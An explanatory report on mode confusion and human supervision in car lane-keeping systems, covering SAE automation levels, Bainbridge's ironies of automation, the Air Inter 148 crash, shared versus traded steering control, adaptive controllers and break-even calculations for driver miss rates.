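# Self-adaptation and human supervision in automated systems: mode confusion in lane-keeping

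## Lane-keeping systems, self-adaptation and mode confusion

A lane-keeping system steers a car to keep it in its lane. Carmakers sell such systems under names like Lane Assist, Autosteer, ProPilot Assist and Super Cruise. Some steer the car back only when it drifts towards a line, while others steer the whole time. With almost all of them, the driver must still supervise, which means watching the system closely enough to notice when it fails and correct it in time.

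Many lane-keeping systems change their behaviour during a drive. They may stop steering when the road markings fade, start again when the markings return, or require hands on the wheel on one stretch of motorway and not on the next. Each change usually has a sound engineering reason, but the driver has to keep track of it. A driver who misses a change may wrongly expect the car to steer through the next bend. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this kind of mistaken belief mode confusion. Much of what they know about it comes from aircraft cockpits.

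### How a car keeps its lane

A camera behind the windscreen films the road ahead, and software detects the painted lane lines in the image. The software uses the lines to estimate the car's position in the lane, its angle to the lines, and how sharply the lane bends. A controller turns these estimates into a steering force, which grows as the car moves further from its intended path or points further away from it. The power steering's electric motor applies that force to the steering column. The driver's hands act on the same column, so the two forces add, and carmakers keep the motor's force small enough for the driver to overpower. The cycle repeats many times a second.

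Lane-keeping depends on first detecting the lane correctly. Snow, worn paint or an old line still visible after roadworks can cause the software to find no lane or the wrong one. If it finds no lane, the system normally stops steering. If it finds the wrong one, it keeps steering, but in the wrong direction. The driver has to catch both errors, although the system changes what it is doing only in the first case.

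Lane-keeping systems differ in how much of the steering they take over, and so in what they leave to the driver.

| Kind of system | When it steers | SAE level | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure prevention | Briefly, when the car is about to leave the lane | 0 | Steer and control speed as usual |
| Lane centring alone | Continuously, near the middle of the lane | 1 | Control speed and supervise the steering |
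| Lane centring with adaptive cruise control | Continuously, near the middle of the lane | 2 | Supervise steering and speed throughout |
| Automated lane keeping | Continuously, on motorways | 3 | Take over when the car requests it |

Adaptive cruise control, in the third row, holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front. The levels come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE International that runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself everywhere. In the 2018 edition, SAE reasoned that a safety system that intervenes only for a moment does not change the driver's role. Lane departure prevention is therefore Level 0, even though it turns the wheel.

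On the summary chart from SAE International (2021), the driver's duty is the same from Level 0 to Level 2. People using these features are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", and they must supervise constantly. But the work that would keep them occupied shrinks as the level rises, and at Level 2, or partial automation, almost none is left. Some cars offer Level 2 in a hands-required mode and a hands-free mode. The driver must watch the road in both, but may let go of the wheel in hands-free mode.

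Automated lane-keeping systems, unlike Level 2 systems, do not require the driver to supervise. The driver may read or watch a film until the car requests a takeover, and then has about ten seconds to respond under the United Nations regulation for these systems. Mercedes-Benz obtained German approval for such a system in 2021, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h. The difficulty with these systems is the handover. Level 2 is the harder case for this report because the driver has to notice problems without being prompted.

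### Self-adaptation, modes and the override

A system self-adapts when it changes its own behaviour, without a command from the operator, in response to its surroundings, its own performance or the operator. In Honda cars with Traffic Jam Assist, for example, one function steers below 45 mph (72 km/h) and another takes over above that speed without the driver pressing anything. Nissan's ProPilot Assist steers below 31 mph (50 km/h) only while it is tracking a car ahead, so it can stop steering when that car turns off the road.

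A mode is a state in which the system follows one set of rules and the operator has a particular job. Active lane centring and standby are different modes because in standby the driver has to do all the steering. Some self-adaptation happens within a single mode. For example, a system may steer slightly more firmly in a crosswind without changing the driver's job. Changes that alter the driver's job matter most for supervision.

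The driver can also override the system, for example by steering against it or braking, so that the driver's input takes precedence over the system's. In some designs an override also changes the mode, so a driver who intends only a small correction can switch off the automated steering.

### Mode confusion and its near relatives

Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the system is in a different mode from the one it is actually in. Its opposite, mode awareness, means knowing the current mode and what it requires of the operator. The term "confusion" is slightly misleading because a driver in this state often feels quite certain about the mode.

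*What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late because they wrongly believe the distance-keeping system is active. SWOV calls the late braking a mode error. Distinguishing the mistaken belief from the action is useful because a driver can be wrong about the mode for miles of straight, empty road without anything happening.

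Mode confusion can look the same from outside as several other failures, with the car crossing the line and the driver correcting late or not at all. Suppose a car with lane centring is approaching a bend. If the markings have worn away and the system has dropped into standby, but the driver thinks it is still steering, that is mode confusion. If the driver knows the system is active and trusts it to get round a bend that is too tight for the force the motor can apply, that is overreliance. Overreliance means trusting the system more than its abilities justify, even with a correct understanding of its mode. If the driver knows the mode and its limits but is reading a message when the car runs wide, that is distraction.

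An automation surprise is an action by the automation that the operator did not expect. For example, the steering wheel may suddenly turn towards a slip road because the camera has followed the wrong line. Mode confusion is a common cause of such surprises, but in this example the driver knew which mode the system was in.

In practice the categories overlap. A driver reading a message will miss the icon that turns from green to grey, so distraction leads to mode confusion. The categories still need separate treatment because their remedies differ. A clearer display can correct a wrong belief about the mode, but it does much less for a driver who reads the display correctly and expects too much of the car.

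### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that supervising a machine can be harder than operating it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system, but they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including stepping in when the machine cannot cope.

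Taking over from automation requires more skill than routine operation, but automation takes away the chance to practice. Manual skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how strongly to act and when. A once-expert operator who takes over after a long period of monitoring may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. The operator also knows less about the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

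Bainbridge pointed to vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She argued that automatic alarms must therefore do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarms stop working. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

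Bainbridge relied on other people's studies and wrote about trained staff in industrial plants, so the argument applies only partly to cars. A driver using lane centring still has a changing road in view, and anyone who steers by hand on some trips maintains the skill. In other respects, drivers are worse off than plant operators. Few private drivers have ever practised handling a lane-centring failure in a simulator, and they may have a second or two to respond, while some plant operators have minutes.

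Bainbridge also made the smaller point that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against its effects until it no longer can. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The camouflage problem applies almost directly to cars. When a lane-keeping system holds a car straight in a strong crosswind, the driver doesn't feel the wind through the steering wheel until the motor reaches its limit.

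### Modes that change without a command

In Bainbridge's account, the operator must notice when the machine is running badly. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, added that the operator must know which of the machine's many modes is active.

Earlier research on mode error had dealt mostly with simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user acted. The typical error was an action that suited a different mode. But cockpit automation could now change modes not only at the pilot's request but also when the aircraft reached a preprogrammed altitude or when the system was protecting it from an unsafe state. The pilot's commands could also have indirect effects. In one design, selecting a lower altitude triggered a descent mode that ignored the programmed altitude limits, but only if the aircraft was within 200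 feet of its previous target.

Sarter and Woods therefore widened the subject from mode error to mode awareness, the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. They pointed out that people typically err with a device that waits for input by taking a wrong action, but can err with a system that acts by itself for long periods by failing to act. The second kind of mistake is to be expected with lane centring, when the system drops out and the driver fails to steer.

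Twenty airline pilots also flew a mission on a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of the cockpit. During an aborted take-off, 65% of the pilots did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, was controlling the thrust. Only four of the twenty managed the automation completely correctly, and one of them explained that he had been trying to follow standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Some of the pilots who made mistakes could describe the active modes afterwards, so they had the knowledge but had not been able to use it in time. Pilots also had difficulty looking ahead, and only five knew when to expect the indication that the go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing, would be available.

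These percentages do not measure how often pilots lose track of modes on ordinary flights, because the sample was small and the researchers had filled the scenario with events that would expose gaps in mode awareness. Still, trained professionals lost track of the automation when the situation was unusual and hurried, which is a concern for car design because private drivers have far less training. A lane-keeping system also has far fewer modes than a flight management system, but pilot studies cannot show how much this offsets drivers' lesser training.

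Sarter and Woods blamed displays that left pilots to work out the automation's state for themselves, and gaps in the pilots' understanding of how the modes worked. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, divides the problem slightly differently, into misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and difficulty with prediction. This division is useful for cars too, because a driver may correctly read "active" on the display and still not know that the system will stop steering at the next junction.

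### Air Inter 148

On 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 on a flight from Lyon to Strasbourg struck a mountain during its approach, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The autopilot could descend in two modes. In one the pilot set a vertical speed in feet per minute, and in the other a flight path angle in degrees. Both settings used the same knob and appeared in the same window, and a push-button switched between the modes.

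According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Airbus A320-111*, the crew intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which would have appeared as "-3.3". In vertical speed mode, "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at that rate instead of the roughly 800 feet per minute the approach called for, and hit the ground about 45 seconds later. The active mode was indicated near the number.

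The French investigators did not treat this as a proven case of mode confusion. In the Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (online edition, 2022), they wrote that they could not establish the reason for the descent rate "with any degree of certainty". They considered it "quite probable" that the crew had either misunderstood the mode or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the equipment had malfunctioned. In its summary of their findings, the FAA makes a slightly stronger claim, calling the specific slip between the two modes "highly probable".

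The Commission of Investigation was not wholly consistent about the role of the cockpit design. In the body of its report (Commission of Investigation, 2022), it could not demonstrate any direct causal link between the layout of the controls and the accident. But in its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (2022), it counted aspects of that layout as a contributory factor and warned that a crew glancing at the mode displays could misunderstand the automation.

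The pilots also had only about 160 and 60 hours on this type of aircraft, they skipped many of the required cross-checks, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. Under every hypothesis the Commission kept open, the crew failed to notice that the aircraft was descending four times too fast. Later displays show the same setting as "-3300".

If the probable explanation is right, one of the pilots made the setting and the autopilot did not change mode by itself, so mode confusion can arise without self-adaptation. Self-adaptation removes another protection against it, because an operator who has given no command has no action of their own to remember or check.

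### Fewer failures, and fewer of them caught

The Commission also described a compromise that every operator of an automatic system has to make. Operators with little confidence in the system check it constantly and risk overload, while those with great confidence delegate more, check less, and risk missing what is happening. Improving the automation is likely to push people towards the second risk.

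For lane-keeping the conflict is as follows. Self-adaptation that works well lets the car hold its lane in more conditions, so the driver has fewer failures to catch. It also gives the driver less practice, less reason to keep watching and often more modes to follow, and each of these can lower the chance of catching any one failure. The danger depends on both quantities:

uncaught failures = number of failures × chance that the driver misses each one

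A more reliable lane-keeping system can leave more failures uncaught if its driver misses a larger share of them. In an invented example, a system fails 10 times in 10,000 km and the driver misses 1 failure in 100, which gives 0.1 uncaught failures. An improved version fails only twice over the same distance, but its driver misses 1 failure in 10, so the number of uncaught failures doubles to 0.2. With a fivefold cut in failures, the new version is safer only if the driver's chance of missing one rises less than fivefold, in this case to below 5 in 100. This calculation treats all failures as equally dangerous, which they are not. Engineers can estimate the number of failures by running the car, but they also have to study the driver to estimate the chance of a miss.

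## Deciding how much the system may adapt

How often a driver misses a failure depends partly on how much the system's behaviour changes during a drive. Designers need to limit those changes early, because the display, the override and the driver tests all depend on the limits. A sensible first step is to list everything about the steering that can change without a command from the driver.

### What can change without a command

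A lane-keeping system can change in five main ways, over periods ranging from a fraction of a second to months. For each, the designer should ask whether the driver can see the change, predict it and reverse it.

| What changes | How quickly | Can the driver see it? | Can the driver predict it? | Can the driver reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, as roads and markings change | In about a second | On the display | Sometimes | Partly: the driver can switch the system off but cannot make it steer |
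| Steering force | Many times a second | No, but can often feel it | Roughly, with experience | By steering against it |
| Response to the driver's state | In seconds | Only its effects, such as a warning | Poorly | By looking up or gripping the wheel, if the sensors register it |
| Settings learned over many trips | In weeks | Barely | Barely | Only if the car offers a reset |
| Software | Overnight | In the release notes | No | Usually not |

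Some mode changes are much easier to predict than others. A driver can learn a speed threshold, such as the 45 mph at which Honda's Traffic Jam Assist gives way to another function, and can see on the speedometer when the car is approaching it. Mode changes caused by worn paint are harder to predict, because a line that looks clear enough to the driver may be too faint for the software.

The steering force changes constantly, mostly within a single mode, and drivers follow it through their hands. But De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that the force can become too weak to feel, for instance when the car is already close to its intended path or the driver's grip is light. An active system then feels the same as one in standby.

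Driver monitoring senses the driver's gaze, hands or posture to judge whether the driver is supervising. This gives the system another reason to adapt, but how it should adapt is not obvious. De Winter and colleagues mention the possibility of a car that returns to manual control when it classes the driver as distracted. A steering controller described later in this section instead assists a distracted driver more strongly. Each response has a rationale, but a driver could hardly guess which one a particular car uses.

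Learned settings change more slowly. In some experimental designs, according to de Winter and colleagues, the software shifts the car's intended path to match the driver's corrections. A driver who always edges away from lorries might find after some weeks that the car does so too. The driver should then need to correct the steering less often. But it also means that two cars of the same model behave differently, and that someone who borrows the car cannot tell what it will do beside a lorry.

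Software updates belong on the list because the driver has given no command for the new behaviour and may first encounter it at speed. They are not strictly self-adaptation, because the carmaker makes the change. How regulators and carmakers should control updates is a matter for the approval stage.

Slow changes deserve more suspicion than their pace suggests. When the mode changes, the dashboard at least shows a different icon, but it shows nothing when the car starts to take bends a little wider.

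### Adaptive and adaptable automation

In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to change the division of work between person and system, whereas in adaptive automation the system changes it automatically. An ordinary lane-centring system already mixes the two, because the driver presses a button to start it and it drops into standby by itself when the lane markings fade.

With adaptable automation, the operator makes the changes, and people seldom lose track of a change they have just made. But operators also have to judge when they need help. Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, note in their review of earlier work that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload. Choosing also takes effort, often when the operator can least spare it. Adaptive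 automation makes the choice for the operator but needs a trigger. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, models of the operator's thinking, and combinations of these.

Experiments have not clearly shown whether it is better for the system or the user to switch the automation. *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System for Invoking Automation* reports two experiments. In one, an adaptive system used participants' brain signals to switch a tracking task between automatic and manual. In the other, participants switched it themselves. Those who controlled the automation reported more workload and did worse on a resource management task. Across the two experiments, users of the adaptive system had less workload and were more aware of the gauge settings. But a comparison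 between separate experiments is weaker evidence than a single trial that randomly assigns people to either system.

A process-control experiment with 36 participants compared three kinds of automation. For one group, the automation changed with events, and for another it changed with the participant's own performance. The third group had adaptable automation, which they could change at will. After three hours of training, all participants worked a four-hour session, partly under noise. No group performed clearly better than the others. Participants with adaptable automation managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose automation responded to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

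Pooled data from five experiments with 154 participants suggest that people use adaptable automation less flexibly than its name implies. Participants could choose among up to six levels, but about 95% used one level more than half of the time, usually one in the middle of the range. If drivers behave similarly, they will mostly choose an assistance level once and keep it.

Other experiments compared adaptive automation with automation that never changes. In a study by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009), people supervised an uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle on a simulated reconnaissance mission. An aid that identified targets was absent, always on, or switched on according to how well the person was detecting changes on the display. Zhou and Liao report that workload was lower and situation awareness better with the adaptive aid than in either of the other conditions. In a driving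 experiment, however, adjusting the automation to the current demands of the task raised workload and lowered performance.

In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry and found that adaptive automation reliably lowered workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust developed better when events or the operator's state triggered the adaptation, and when the operator could see what was happening. These are averages over industrial tasks, where missing a change in the automation is seldom dangerous within seconds, as it can be in lane-keeping.

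In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) let 29 drivers switch adaptive cruise control on or off whenever they liked. Each drove the same simulated route six times, for about eight minutes each, in three levels of traffic complexity, with and without mental arithmetic. They used adaptive cruise control for less of the time in complex traffic, but the arithmetic had no significant effect on their use of it. With only 29 drivers, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the pattern fits the worry that drivers may adjust to the traffic they can see but not to their own distraction.

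In a proposal for adaptive driving automation, Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, try to put driver and car on one scale. They give each a deficit between 0, when all its resources are available for driving, and 1, when none are, and combine them:

cumulative deficit = vehicle deficit + driver deficit − 1

A positive result means that the driver and car together cannot do the whole task. Suppose the car has a deficit of 0.4 and a distracted driver has one of 0.7, giving a result of +0.1. More automation might cut the car's deficit to 0.2 and bring the result to −0.1. But if the driver then pays even less attention and the driver's deficit rises to 0.9, the result returns to +0.1. Halin and colleagues acknowledge that more automation may reduce the driver's involvement, but they leave open how to choose the right level. They have not tested the framework on drivers, and nobody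 yet has a reliable way to measure its quantities.

Lane-keeping automation cannot be purely adaptable, because the driver cannot make the system follow markings that it cannot detect. The designer can choose whether to leave other changes to the driver, such as resuming steering when the markings return or entering a hands-free mode. A cautious rule is to let the system start only the changes that its own limits force on it, and to have the driver start every change that gives it more of the steering. Each period in which the system is supposed to be steering then begins with an action that the driver can remember. On a road with patchy paint, however, the driver would have to press a button repeatedly, which the experiments above suggest would be tiring.

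### Shared or traded control

Designers also have to decide whether steering control is traded or shared. In traded control, either the driver or the system steers, and control passes between them. In shared control, both steer at the same time, and each can sense the other's force on the wheel. A hands-free mode uses traded control, while a hands-required mode may use either. Control is traded if a small correction by the driver makes the system disengage, and shared if the system keeps applying force while the driver corrects.

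De Winter and colleagues present the disagreement as a debate, which developed from ten years of staged arguments in their human factors lectures. David Abbink argues for shared control, Joost de Winter argues for traded control, and Sebastiaan Petermeijer tries to find out where each is right.

Abbink argues that the familiar problems of automation come from trading control rather than from automation itself. Airlines can trade control safely because they select and train their pilots and put two in each cockpit, and because those pilots usually have time to react. None of this is true of private cars. A driver who shares control feels what the system is doing and where it reaches its limits. His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane,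 while all those who had handed over the steering left the road.

De Winter replies that a total sensor failure just before a bend is rare and comes at about the worst moment imaginable. He finds little benefit from shared control in routine driving. On a narrow simulated road, drivers strayed on average 0.087 m from the lane centre when steering manually and 0.074 m with shared control. The difference was larger on a wider road, where they strayed 0.23 m when steering manually and 0.14 or 0.16 m with shared control, depending on the design. An automatic controller can hold the lane more accurately than drivers can with manual or shared control. Drivers also lost some of the safety benefit by driving faster, averaging 113.3 km/h with shared control and 105.7 km/h without it, although the researchers could prevent this by weakening the guidance above a set speed.

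He adds that shared control does not eliminate mode confusion. The forces are sometimes too weak to feel, so drivers cannot rely on the wheel to know whether the system is active, and cars with shared control still need status lights. Shared control also produces conflicts whenever the driver's intended path differs from the system's. In one survey of commercial systems, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control.

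De Winter's strongest numbers are for emergency steering around a pedestrian. Using a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, he estimates that if the automation acts correctly in 99% of emergencies and steers into danger in the other 1%, 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions with full automation, 55 with strongly guided shared control and 228 with weakly guided shared control. Abbink wants to exclude emergency systems from the comparison because they do what people cannot, and de Winter accuses him of unfairly changing the terms of the debate. Abbink's argument is stronger for lane-keeping, because a swerve around a pedestrian is over in a moment and needs no supervisor, whereas lane centring runs for hours and the driver has to catch its errors.

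Petermeijer criticizes both traded and shared control. He writes that there is little evidence that keeping their hands on the wheel keeps drivers attentive, and that a driver might well be physically engaged while thinking about something else. He and others compared the two arrangements on a test track, using the same steering algorithm to guide a car uncomfortably close past a parked one. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With shared control, they could correct the path and keep the system on, but had to push against it. They preferred shared control, at least in this situation.

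The common view is that the best way to divide control between driver and system depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a simple road, traded control does better because the system can predict its limits and give the driver plenty of time to take over. On a moderately complex road, where failures come without notice, shared control does better because the driver is already steering. In dense city traffic, the driver may have to do without either. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but de Winter and colleagues illustrate it with curves that do not show measured data, and they acknowledge that few studies have directly compared traded and shared control.

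The hypothesis supports a hands-free mode on well-marked motorways and shared steering on country roads. It does not refute Abbink's other criterion, that control should be shared for as long as the driver is responsible for failures. The driver is always responsible at Level 2, so anyone who accepts this criterion has to reject hands-free partial automation even on the simplest road.

### A controller that varies its assistance

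Shared control leaves open how hard the system should push. The obvious answer is to push harder when the driver needs more help, and Nguyen, Sentouh and colleagues (2020), in *Shared Lateral Control with On-Line Adaptation of the Automation Degree*, designed a controller that does this continuously. It calculates a torque *u* that would keep the car on its path, then applies only a share of it:

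assistance torque = μ × *u*

The share μ depends on a number θ, the driver's activity, which runs from 0 to 1:

μ = 1 / (1 + |(θ − ω₃) / ω₁|^(2ω₂)) + μ_min

In the published design, ω₁ is 0.38, ω₂ is −2, ω₃ is 0.5 and μ_min is 0.25. These values make the curve U-shaped. Assistance is lowest, at a quarter of *u*, when the driver is moderately active, and rises to almost all of *u* when the driver is least or most active. The reasoning is that drivers need help both when they have too little to do and when they have too much.

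Activity in turn depends on how hard the driver is steering and on what driver monitoring reports:

θ = 1 − exp(−(2*T*)³ × *DS*³)

Here *T* is the driver's torque as a share of the maximum, and *DS* is the driver's state, from 0 (distracted or tired) to 1 (fully alert).

| Driver | *DS* | *T* | Activity θ | Share of assistance μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, not steering | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Alert, steering moderately | 1 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
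| Alert, steering hard | 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Half alert, steering moderately | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Distracted, steering by any amount | 0 | Any | 0 | 1.00 |

Nguyen and colleagues tested the design entirely in simulation, with a mathematical model in place of the driver. In a test on a winding road, μ started at 1 while the system steered alone, fell to 0.28 when the driver joined in, and rose to 0.96 when the driver was working hard. Road curvature affects the assistance indirectly, by making the driver steer, and does not appear in the formulas.

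In another test the driver began to change lanes on a straight road, and the controller had no information about the plan. For the first five seconds *DS* was 0, and the controller resisted with full assistance and prevented the manoeuvre. When the researchers set *DS* to 1, μ dropped to 0.25 and the driver changed lanes without difficulty.

The last row of the table shows why the lane change was blocked. When *DS* is 0, θ is also 0 whatever the driver does with the wheel, so steering harder, as people normally do to insist, doesn't change the assistance. The row for an alert driver who steers hard has a less obvious problem. If this driver is swerving around a fallen load that the camera has not detected, the formula gives a μ close to 1, and a controller still aiming for the middle of the lane opposes the swerve with nearly its full force. None of the published tests covers that case.

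### When adaptation overrides the driver

A system that can overrule its supervisor protects against some dangers. A driver who reaches for a phone may pull the wheel without meaning to, and a drowsy driver may drift towards the next lane. In both cases the car's planned path is better than the one the driver is steering, and a firm push towards the lane centre could prevent a crash.

The drawback is that the system also discards what an attentive driver knows. Driver monitoring makes mistakes, and these are especially likely during lane changes, because a careful driver looks in the mirror and over a shoulder before moving out. A crude gaze sensor could classify this as distraction. Even a fairly good sensor would block more good lane changes than bad ones, because most drivers who change lanes are paying attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distracted drivers make 20 of every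 1,000 lane changes, and that the sensor flags 90% of distracted drivers and 5% of attentive ones. The system would block 18 lane changes by distracted drivers and 49 by attentive ones, so nearly three in four of its interventions would be wrong.

Averaging the driver's and the system's commands can be unsafe even when each command is safe. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, criticises the common method of taking a weighted average of the two. If a driver steers left around an obstacle and the system steers right, the average goes straight into the obstacle. Designers can add a guard that ignores any human input the system judges unsafe, but it may also reject good commands. In Trautman's example, a robot in a corridor meets a crowd waiting for a lift. The operator hears that the lift is coming, realises that the crowd is about to clear, and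 sends the robot straight on. The guard rejects the command, and the robot gets stuck at the edge of the crowd.

Trautman proposes instead that the system find the most probable combination of futures for operator, machine and surroundings, and act on it. In his driving example, a startled driver jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic, and the method disregards that input. His cases are thought experiments, and the method depends on a good model of what the driver might be trying to do. It could still overrule a driver whose reason for steering is missing from the model.

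Blocking the driver's corrections also undermines supervision, because the driver can then notice failures but not correct them. At Level 2, the driver would still be responsible for the result. How strong the steering may be and which driver inputs must always take effect are questions of override design.

### When software should ask a person

Software engineers have met a similar problem in other systems, such as data centres and sensor networks. They usually describe self-adaptation as a loop. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the software monitors itself and its surroundings, analyses whether it is meeting its goals, plans a change if it is not, and executes the plan. The four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge.

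In a lane-keeping system, the loop might begin with the software monitoring how clearly the camera detects each line. The software then analyses whether its estimate of the lane is still good enough for steering. If not, it plans a response, perhaps to rely on one line, follow the car ahead, or go into standby. It executes a switch to standby by fading out the steering force and changing the icon. Separating these steps helps designers because each raises a different question about the driver, who may be unable to see what the software detected, may not know what counts as good enough, or may miss the change.

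A person *in* this loop takes part in it by supplying information, choosing among plans or carrying one out. A person *on* the loop watches it run and steps in when necessary. *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022) reports that practitioners in industry want people on the loop, because consulting a person about every adaptation creates a bottleneck. Li and colleagues name transparency as one of the conditions for this to work, along with learning what users prefer and dividing the work sensibly.

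The driver of a lane-centring car is partly on the loop and partly in it. The driver is on the loop because the system changes to standby without asking for approval, and in the loop because the plan works only if the driver starts steering. The software therefore gives the driver a task, possibly without checking whether the driver is available.

*Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015) models when it is worthwhile to give a person such a task. It uses the example of software that collects data from wind and solar plants. When new devices join the network, the software can activate another processing node itself, which adds 80 data requests per second and takes effect within about 10 seconds. It can instead ask an operator, who can also rearrange the existing devices. This adds 150 requests per second, but if the operator has not succeeded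 within 50 seconds, the software falls back on the automatic method.

Three factors describe the operator. Opportunity means being on site and not busy, and without it the software does not send the operator a request. Willingness falls with stress, from 1 at no stress to 0 at the maximum of 10. Capability depends on a training score between 0 and 1. It is 1 for scores above 0.8, equals the score between 0.4 and 0.8, and is a third of the score below 0.4. The probability of success is willingness multiplied by capability, so it is 0.8 for an operator with a stress level of 2 and a training score of 0.9, and 0.3 for one with a stress level of 5 and a score of 0.6.

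The researchers then treated the problem as a game in which the software and operator together try to maximize utility, mostly for speed and partly for low cost. A program called a model checker calculated the highest utility the two could guarantee for each combination of stress and training. Full automation always scored 112.75. Asking the operator scored above 140 at best and close to zero when the operator was untrained or overstressed, with an average of 114.66. Choosing the better option in each case raised the average to 118.17. Asking was the better option in about 45% of the combinations, and never when training was below 0.4 or stress was above 8.

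These results come from a model without live operators, and the 45% is a share of the combinations the researchers tried, so it does not measure how often each occurs at a real plant. The pattern is still useful for lane-keeping. Averaged over all operators, asking was barely better than never asking, and the benefit came from knowing when to ask. A lane-keeping system that drops into standby in a bend treats a driver who is watching the road the same as one who is looking for a dropped coin.

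The comparison is limited because the operator had 50 seconds, while the driver may have only two. The plant's software could also fall back on an automatic method that always worked in the model, while a car that has lost the markings may only be able to slow down. The model also assumes that operator and software share the same goals, which may not hold for a driver who wants to read a message. Among later papers, *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2020) addresses when to explain things to the person, and *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) addresses how to prepare people for a task.

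### A break-even calculation

A design team considering an adaptive function needs a way to tell whether the gain in reliability is worth the loss in supervision. The earlier formula for uncaught failures gives a rough test if each uncaught failure counts as one unsafe event.

In a hypothetical example, a fixed system fails 20 times in 1,000 hours and its drivers miss 2% of the failures, which gives 0.4 unsafe events. An adaptive system handles more kinds of road and fails only 8 times in the same period, but its drivers miss 6% of the failures because they have less to do and more modes to follow. That gives 0.48 unsafe events, 20% more than the fixed system, even though the adaptive system fails 60% less often.

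The break-even miss rate is the old system's unsafe events divided by the new system's failures. Here 0.4 divided by 8 is 0.05, so the adaptive system is safer only if its drivers miss fewer than 5% of the failures. If drivers will go on missing 6% whatever the display looks like, the team can divide 0.4 by 0.06 to find the failure limit: the system must fail fewer than 6.7 times in 1,000 hours to be safer.

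The model treats all failures as equally serious and leaves out several other factors, only some of which favour adaptation. One that does is that a system that stays active on more roads may prevent many lane departures by inattentive drivers. De Winter's complaint that critics of automation forget the lives it saves applies here.

Correct mode changes are missing as well. If a system detects that the markings have gone and drops into standby, an engineer would not call it a failure, but a driver who misses the change is in the same danger. Suppose the adaptive system also makes 30 such changes in 1,000 hours and drivers miss 1% of them. This adds 0.3 unsafe events and brings the total to 0.78, nearly twice the figure for the fixed system. (For simplicity, the fixed system makes none.)

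A single miss rate also averages over different drivers and different kinds of failure. Adaptation tends to remove the easy failures and leave the strange ones, and drivers who have not seen a failure for months will probably be slower to catch the next. A team that applies the 2% miss rate from its old system to the new one is assuming that adaptation has not changed how often drivers miss failures, which is what it should be checking.

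The miss rate is also hard to measure. To estimate a rate of about 6% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, a team would need to observe about 2,200 independent failures. At 8 failures per 1,000 hours, that would take about 270,000 hours of driving. Staging failures in a simulator or on a test track is much quicker, but drivers there may be more alert than on their way home from work. The calculation can still show how good supervision would have to be, though for most designs it will not prove that an adaptive function is safe. Sometimes the required standard is so high that the team can drop the idea.

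### Practical limits on adaptation

The limits that follow from this are judgements, because no experiment has tested them together. They differ for each kind of change in the inventory.

The steering force can vary freely within a mode as long as the driver's job stays the same and the driver can always overpower the force, whatever value driver monitoring produces, including a wrong one. The force should also not grow because the driver is pushing harder against it. The controller of Nguyen and colleagues would need changes to meet these last two requirements before it went into a car.

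The system should have few modes and switch between them based on things the driver can observe, such as speed or the type of road. Where a switch has to depend on something the driver can't observe, such as the software's confidence in its lane-line detection, the system should stay in the new mode for a minimum time so that it doesn't switch rapidly between steering and standby. The driver should start any change that gives the system more control over the steering. Designers still need to check the modes separately for hidden sources of confusion, which is far easier when there are few modes.

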